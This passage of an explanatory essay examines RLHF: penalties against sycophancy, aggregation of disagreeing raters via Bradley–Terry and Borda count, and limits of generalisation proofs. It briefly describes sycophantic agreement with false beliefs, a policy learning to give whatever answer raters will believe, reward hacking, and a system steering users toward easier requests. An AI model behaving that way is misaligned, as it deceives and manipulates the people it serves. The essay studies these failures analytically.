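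Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data before training, so that agreement isn't usually rewarded when a user needs correcting. Their comparison of datasets makes this plausible, but they haven't shown that a policy trained on balanced data is less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. On prompts that contain a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its level in the starting model is

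$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where *m*₁ is the starting model's average of e^(*r*/β) over agreeing replies and *m*₀ is the same average over the others. They prove that, of all policies that meet this condition, the result is the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum.

In the Australian example at β = 1, the two averages are 7.39 and 1.67, so λ is 1.49 and the reward for "It's Sydney" falls from 2 to 0.51. Its probability stays at 0.02, and true quality is 0.60, compared with 0.50 without the penalty. The penalty matters far more under strong optimisation. At β = 0.25, λ is 1.23, and true quality rises to 0.93 with the penalty but falls to −0.48 without it. Optimising harder improves the text when the penalty is applied because the reward no longer favours the false answer.

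Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. But the researchers didn't train a policy with their own penalty, and it is unknown whether the penalty would preserve the other benefits of RLHF.

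The method also needs a program that detects agreement, which is hard to detect when a reply agrees only by leaving something out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The developer must also know which of the users' beliefs are false. Trivia questions have answer keys, but many of the disputed medical, moral and political claims on which sycophancy does most harm do not.

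## Whether a high reward amounts to alignment with human values

On a disputed moral or political question, no answer key can show whether the raters were right. Anyone who claims that a policy with a high learned reward is aligned with human values therefore needs an argument that leads from the raters' choices to the policy's behaviour in use. That argument has five premises:

1. When people compare two replies, their choices express what they value.
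2. One score per reply can stand for the judgements of many people.
3. The learned score is right about the text that the trained policy writes.
4. Training finds a policy that scores well.
5. A policy that behaves well in training also behaves well in use.

### Preferences, judgements and values

A rater who glances at the Australian example and picks "It's Sydney" because it sounds friendly is expressing a momentary preference. If the same rater looks up the capital, thinks about what the user needs and then picks "It's Canberra", that choice is a considered judgement. The reason behind it, that an assistant should be honest, is a value. A comparison dataset records only which reply the rater picked, not whether a momentary preference, a considered judgement or a value led to the choice.

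In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences contain too little information to represent values, because a preference only ranks two options. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty and helpfulness, which philosophers call thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. The reason behind a preference matters on new prompts. A rater who chooses "It's Canberra" over "It's Sydney" may like true answers, being corrected or longer city names, and only someone who knows which can predict what the rater would choose when the user is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a related technical fault in current methods, which often learn what correlates with people's feedback instead of what causes it.

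Some options may also be impossible to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. If people split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two options equal scores. But staying with a small grant is clearly better than staying without one, and people might still split evenly between that and moving. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, because staying with the grant and staying without it would both have to score the same as moving, and therefore the same as each other.

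*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on psychology experiments in which people seem to construct their preferences when asked. For example, they respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate". According to the paper, training on such choices can still be defensible. If an annotator picks reply A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind, A has a real but weak advantage, and the Bradley–Terry gap is log 3 = 1.10. If the annotator picks A just as often because it usually appears first on the screen, the gap is also 1.10 but reflects only the form's layout.

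Defenders can accept all this and still treat people's choices as evidence of their values. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) describes this view, which it takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. For instance, a preference for replies without offensive stereotypes can suggest that people value fairness.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves offer a stronger defence by pointing out that raters in RLHF usually judge how well a reply follows instructions, or whether it is truthful or harmless, and rarely report what they would personally enjoy. In practice, RLHF therefore teaches a model an approximation of the standards that raters were asked to apply, even though developers describe it as learning preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept a single numerical reward for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving homework, where people readily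 trade time against comfort or correctness against length.

This defence makes the premise more plausible but leaves open whether the standards are good ones. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, so measuring them more accurately wouldn't make them a good target. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) makes the more limited point that a system that copied the choices of people with circular preferences would reproduce their lack of oversight instead of serving their interests.

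The premise that a high reward amounts to alignment is weakest for an assistant that someone uses for years. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current fine-tuning methods treat preferences as uniform across people and fixed over time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction with AI systems. If they do, a test of whether users get what they want can't distinguish an assistant that respects them from one that has changed what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align a general assistant with the norms of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people affected. Raters could judge replies against those norms, so this criticism applies more to what RLHF optimizes for than to its algorithm.

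### One score for people who disagree

Some disagreement between raters comes from haste, but some comes from caring about different things. Suppose three people rank the Australian replies as follows:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the truth, or failing that an admission of doubt | "It's Canberra" | "Unsure" | "It's Sydney" |
| Dislikes contradiction, but also flattery | "Unsure" | "It's Sydney" | "It's Canberra" |
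| Wants a definite answer, preferably an agreeable one | "It's Sydney" | "It's Canberra" | "Unsure" |

By two votes to one, "It's Canberra" beats "Unsure", "Unsure" beats "It's Sydney", and "It's Sydney" beats "It's Canberra". Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, calls this a Condorcet cycle. To fit a two-thirds majority, the Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of log 2 = 0.69. Three such gaps add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any circle of scores must add up to zero:

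$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + (r_3 - r_1) = 0.$$

The best fit gives all three replies the same score. Each reply wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, which is half overall, as equal scores predict. Training on these scores leaves the policy unchanged, so it still answers "Unsure" 60% of the time. Each rater has a strict ranking, but the result would be the same if all three were indifferent.

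Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the Bradley–Terry model does in general when it doesn't know who made each choice. They proved that it ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average success against all the others. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of raters who prefer reply *a* to reply *b*. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which means that

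$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\left(r(a) - r(b)\right) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The right-hand side adds up the reply's success rates against its rivals. The left-hand side grows with the reply's score, so a reply with a higher total gets a higher score.

A Borda winner can lose to another reply in a direct vote. Suppose 60% of raters rank "It's Canberra" first, "Unsure" second and "It's Sydney" last, while 40% rank "Unsure" first, "It's Sydney" second and "It's Canberra" last. "Unsure" wins the Borda count, even though 60% of raters prefer "It's Canberra" to it.

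| Reply | Total success rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra" | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1.24 |
| "Unsure" | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 1.55 |
| "It's Sydney" | 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4 | 0 |

A majority prefers "It's Canberra" to each alternative, but "Unsure" gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last. If the dataset didn't include "It's Sydney", "It's Canberra" would get the highest score.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their views. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer "It's Sydney" to "Unsure", the totals would be 1.2 for "It's Canberra", 1.0 for "It's Sydney" and 0.8 for "Unsure". The majority would get the reply it wanted, but the false answer would now score higher than "Unsure".

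The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly from all the replies, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. In practice, the replies are usually sampled from a language model. If the two replies in a pair are sampled independently, the same calculation holds, but with each rival reply weighted by how often the language model writes it. The ranking then depends on that model as well as on the raters.

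### The strength of a preference

Comparisons show which option each person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, US aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and prefer other content, which is worth 1 unit to each of them, while information about the grant is worth 10 units to each of the other 20%. Averaged over all users, the grant information is worth 2 units and the other content 0.8. But 80% of the comparisons favor the other content, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant information.

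If the information is instead worth only 2 units to each low-income student, its average value falls to 0.4 and the other content is better on average. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only comparisons must get one case wrong. This proves the paper's impossibility theorem, that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

The best theoretical defence of a single score is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the system prefers any outcome that everyone prefers. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. But calculating that sum requires knowing how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another, which comparisons don't record.

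An assistant has to give one reply to each prompt, so people's judgements have to be combined somehow. Borda count can be a reasonable way to do this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it gives the same ranking as average utility when disagreement acts like identical, independent noise on every reply. They also point out that Borda count tends to give extreme views less weight, which harms the low-income students but can protect everyone else from a small group with dangerous demands.

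### Several scores and explicit voting rules

A developer can keep more of the disagreement by training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The training data didn't include which standard the raters used for each pair. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, and how accurate it was on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

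| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, each reply's score is the 1st percentile of the scores the model predicts for it, so a reply that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other scores badly. The improvement comes from using this low percentile, since the average of the same predicted scores did worse than the ordinary reward model. The researchers tested only the reward models' choices and didn't train a policy with those models.

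Another approach trains a separate reward model for each value and sets their weights according to the context. This makes the tradeoffs visible, but someone still has to choose the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving people unequal votes where there is a reason to. For example, a developer could give copyright holders a veto over a model that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users say they would enjoy it. For judgements about harm, a developer could give more weight to the people most likely to suffer it. Both these rules and counting every comparison equally are political choices.

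A more powerful reward model doesn't remove the conflict. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to distinguish replies that people treat differently, and the other comes from cycles in people's preferences, which no set of scores can fit.

The three-rater cycle has the same structure as their example. A network that represents only whether a reply commits to an answer can't distinguish "It's Canberra" from "It's Sydney". On average, these two beat "Unsure" half the time, so the cycle disappears when they are treated as the same reply. A network that also represents whether the reply contradicts the user can distinguish all three, but it can't fit the cycle. Both networks have a loss 0.057 per comparison above the lowest possible value, the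 first because of the missing feature and the second because of the cycle.

Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse, and in their experiments an intermediate number of features often worked best. Their theorem doesn't prove this conclusion. It only gives a lower limit for each part of the loss, and these limits move in opposite directions as features are added. But a network can ignore extra features, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise if the richer set contains the poorer one. When the total loss rose in the experiments, the likely cause was limited data or imperfect fitting.

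They also cite Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), who show that the Bradley–Terry loss can be reweighted so that a reply everyone prefers to another gets the higher score, and so that the scores follow the majority votes when those votes form a consistent order. Developers can therefore change the voting rule and still use learned rewards. If the majority votes form a cycle, though, every ranking conflicts with at least one of them.

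### The accuracy of the score and the strength of training

The learned score is fairly accurate for text close to the reward model's training data, and people did prefer the replies of moderately optimised policies. The score becomes inaccurate when the policy is over-optimised against it or when raters miss errors.

The premise that training finds a high-scoring policy is safer. The best GRPO runs in the Apple study achieved about three quarters of the largest possible gain in learned reward, but the premise doesn't require the best possible policy.

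These two premises are in tension, however, because raising the reward further usually takes the policy further from the text that raters compared. In the Australian example, the policy that always answers "It's Sydney" gets the highest possible score, but that score is wrong for everything the policy writes.

### Unfamiliar prompts and long tasks

In the early studies, models also behaved well on prompts from new customers, and those trained on Reddit posts did well on news articles, but these prompts were fairly similar to those in training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a reward model to generalise poorly to situations unlike those in which raters made their judgements.

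In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that the meaning of a value can change. Suppose a developer trains a model to be transparent, when that means explaining its reasoning clearly. A later model might write clear and convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. Clarity and faithfulness are then separate standards, and the old ratings don't show which one the raters wanted. Spizzirri doubts that new ratings would help, because raters would still think in the old terms. This seems too pessimistic, since Spizzirri has already explained the distinction and a developer could explain it to raters too.

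Long tasks that use tools are harder to cover. A reward model trained on single replies has no comparisons that show the consequences of a mistaken purchase or a deleted file. Errors also accumulate over many steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being acceptable and errors are independent, a 100-step task has only a 37% chance of being free of errors. A system that detects and corrects its mistakes can do better, but training has to reward the corrections.

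Rewarding a whole conversation can also give a system an incentive to influence what the user asks for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system that maximises its total reward across many contexts, such as a series of requests from one user. If some requests are easier to satisfy, the system can raise its total by persuading the user to make those requests. Training on one reply at a time avoids this incentive because it treats the user's request as fixed.

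Spizzirri cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues as evidence that such failures are real. According to Spizzirri, it found that frontier models working as agents pursued misaligned objectives far more often than supervised evaluations would suggest. The finding supports testing models under the conditions in which people will use them, but it doesn't show that RLHF caused the behaviour or that a method without a fixed target would have prevented it.

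### Outputs and aims

RLHF scores a policy's replies to the training prompts, so two networks that give the same probabilities to replies to those prompts earn the same expected reward, even if they would reply differently to other prompts.

One policy might give the true answer and another whichever answer the rater will believe. Asked for the capital of Australia, both write "It's Canberra" if the rater knows the capital, and both earn the same reward. They differ on questions that the rater can't check, where the second gives whatever answer is easiest to believe. The policies have different "aims", which means only that they continue different patterns on new prompts, not that they have wishes. The reward can't favour either pattern where their outputs agree, so which one the network learns depends on its starting parameters and the details of training.

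A developer can write prompts on which the two patterns give different outputs, such as questions where expert raters know that a common belief is false. Each such prompt rules out some unwanted patterns, but no finite set of prompts rules out all of them.

The starting model may also help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models learn from human text roughly how people use words such as "honest". Honesty might then be easier to learn than pleasing a particular group of raters. That is a reasonable hope, but a high reward alone doesn't show that the model has learned to be honest rather than to please its raters.

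### What the generalisation bound proves

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that under certain conditions a policy trained on a sample of prompts does nearly as well on other prompts from the same source. If *J* is the average reward minus the KL penalty over all such prompts, the trained policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π\* by at most

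$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where *n* is the number of training prompts and Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve the bound.

The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The true reward of every reply is available during training, so there are no raters, comparisons or reward model.
- The true reward is linear, which means that it is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and reply.
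- The policy has exactly the form of the KL-penalised optimum for such a reward, so the best policy is among those it can learn.
- The training prompts cover nearly all the relevant features, and the part they miss shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*.

Because the true reward is part of the training objective, the correct parameters are a solution for any set of prompts. The theorem addresses the risk that training finds other parameters that do equally well on those prompts but worse on new ones. The paper tests the result only in simulations.

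For training that updates on one random prompt at a time, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as *T*^(−1/8), where *T* is the number of steps. Matching the 1/√*n* rate takes about *n*⁴ steps. With InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, that is about 9 × 10¹⁷ steps, so this part of the bound is far too loose to describe real training.

Li, Yi and colleagues conclude that RLHF can learn policies that generalise from limited feedback. Their theorem supports this for a known reward and familiar kinds of prompts. It therefore supports part of the premise that good behaviour carries over to use, but it doesn't show whether the reward is right. They warn that the linear assumption may hide risks when human preferences are more complex, and that stable training will also reproduce biases in the data.

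### What the impossibility claims prove

The impossibility theorem about average utility has the strongest support, because two groups of people with different needs can make the same comparisons. But average utility is a demanding target. A developer could ask people how much each option matters to them, although such ratings are hard to compare between people.

Arrow's theorem and related results in social choice theory show that no voting rule can satisfy certain desirable conditions for every possible set of preferences, but a rule may still work well on the preferences people actually have. Dong and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. But a cycle among poor replies does little harm if most raters agree on the best reply.

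Spizzirri makes the broadest claim, that no fixed target is enough for alignment to stay robust as systems become more capable and autonomous. The argument combines three difficulties: facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose, important values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, and a capable system changes the world for which its developers specified the values. Spizzirri argues that the known remedies for each difficulty depend on something that another of the three rules out. For example, keeping several separate objectives avoids the need for a common scale, but the objectives may change meaning as the system operates.

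This is a philosophical argument, and Spizzirri acknowledges that it doesn't prove that every fixed method must fail. It gives reasons to expect trouble but doesn't measure how much. People also learn values from examples that don't logically settle what is right, and many learn them well enough for others to trust them. The claim applies most strongly to a system that nobody updates, but developers regularly collect new comparisons and retrain their models.

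Spizzirri also announces a theorem in a companion paper. Under this theorem, if developers train a system, freeze it and then monitor it only through a proxy, nobody can guarantee that it will be aligned in every setting where people might use it. Almost no system that learns from data can be expected to come with such a strong guarantee, and a system without one won't necessarily fail in ordinary use.

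### Fixable faults and limits of the method

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separate open problems from limits of the method itself in the title of their survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to Dong and colleagues, the survey's topics include reward hacking, reward models that generalise wrongly, changes in the data, and the difficulty of representing diverse values with one reward. One way to sort such faults is by whether a developer could fix them while still training a policy on one score learned from human comparisons.

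Researchers can reduce several faults within those limits, and some have become less serious since 2023. Better instructions and more time reduce careless ratings. Newer algorithms such as RLOO and GRPO need no value network, and harder tests such as RewardBench 2 reveal errors that older tests did not. Fresh comparisons and ensembles correct some of a reward model's mistakes on new text.

Other faults require a change to the method. One score can't represent cyclic preferences, so keeping that information requires several scores or a different voting rule. Raters can't reliably reward correct work that they are unable to judge. Verifiable rewards have eased this problem for mathematics and programming, but only by replacing the raters with a check. Two policies that differ only on prompts outside training also receive the same scores in training, even with verifiable rewards.

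Defenders of RLHF don't have to claim that a high reward proves alignment. Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of much larger models trained without RLHF, and its replies contained fewer invented facts. Even Spizzirri accepts RLHF for bounded tools under outside monitoring. On this view, RLHF is one safeguard alongside filters, tests before release and limits on what a system may do.

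If training leaves 2% of replies harmful and an independent filter catches 90% of those, users get a harmful reply about 0.2% of the time. But if the same raters' judgements shaped both the training and the filter, the filter may miss the same harmful replies that training did, so the share could be higher.
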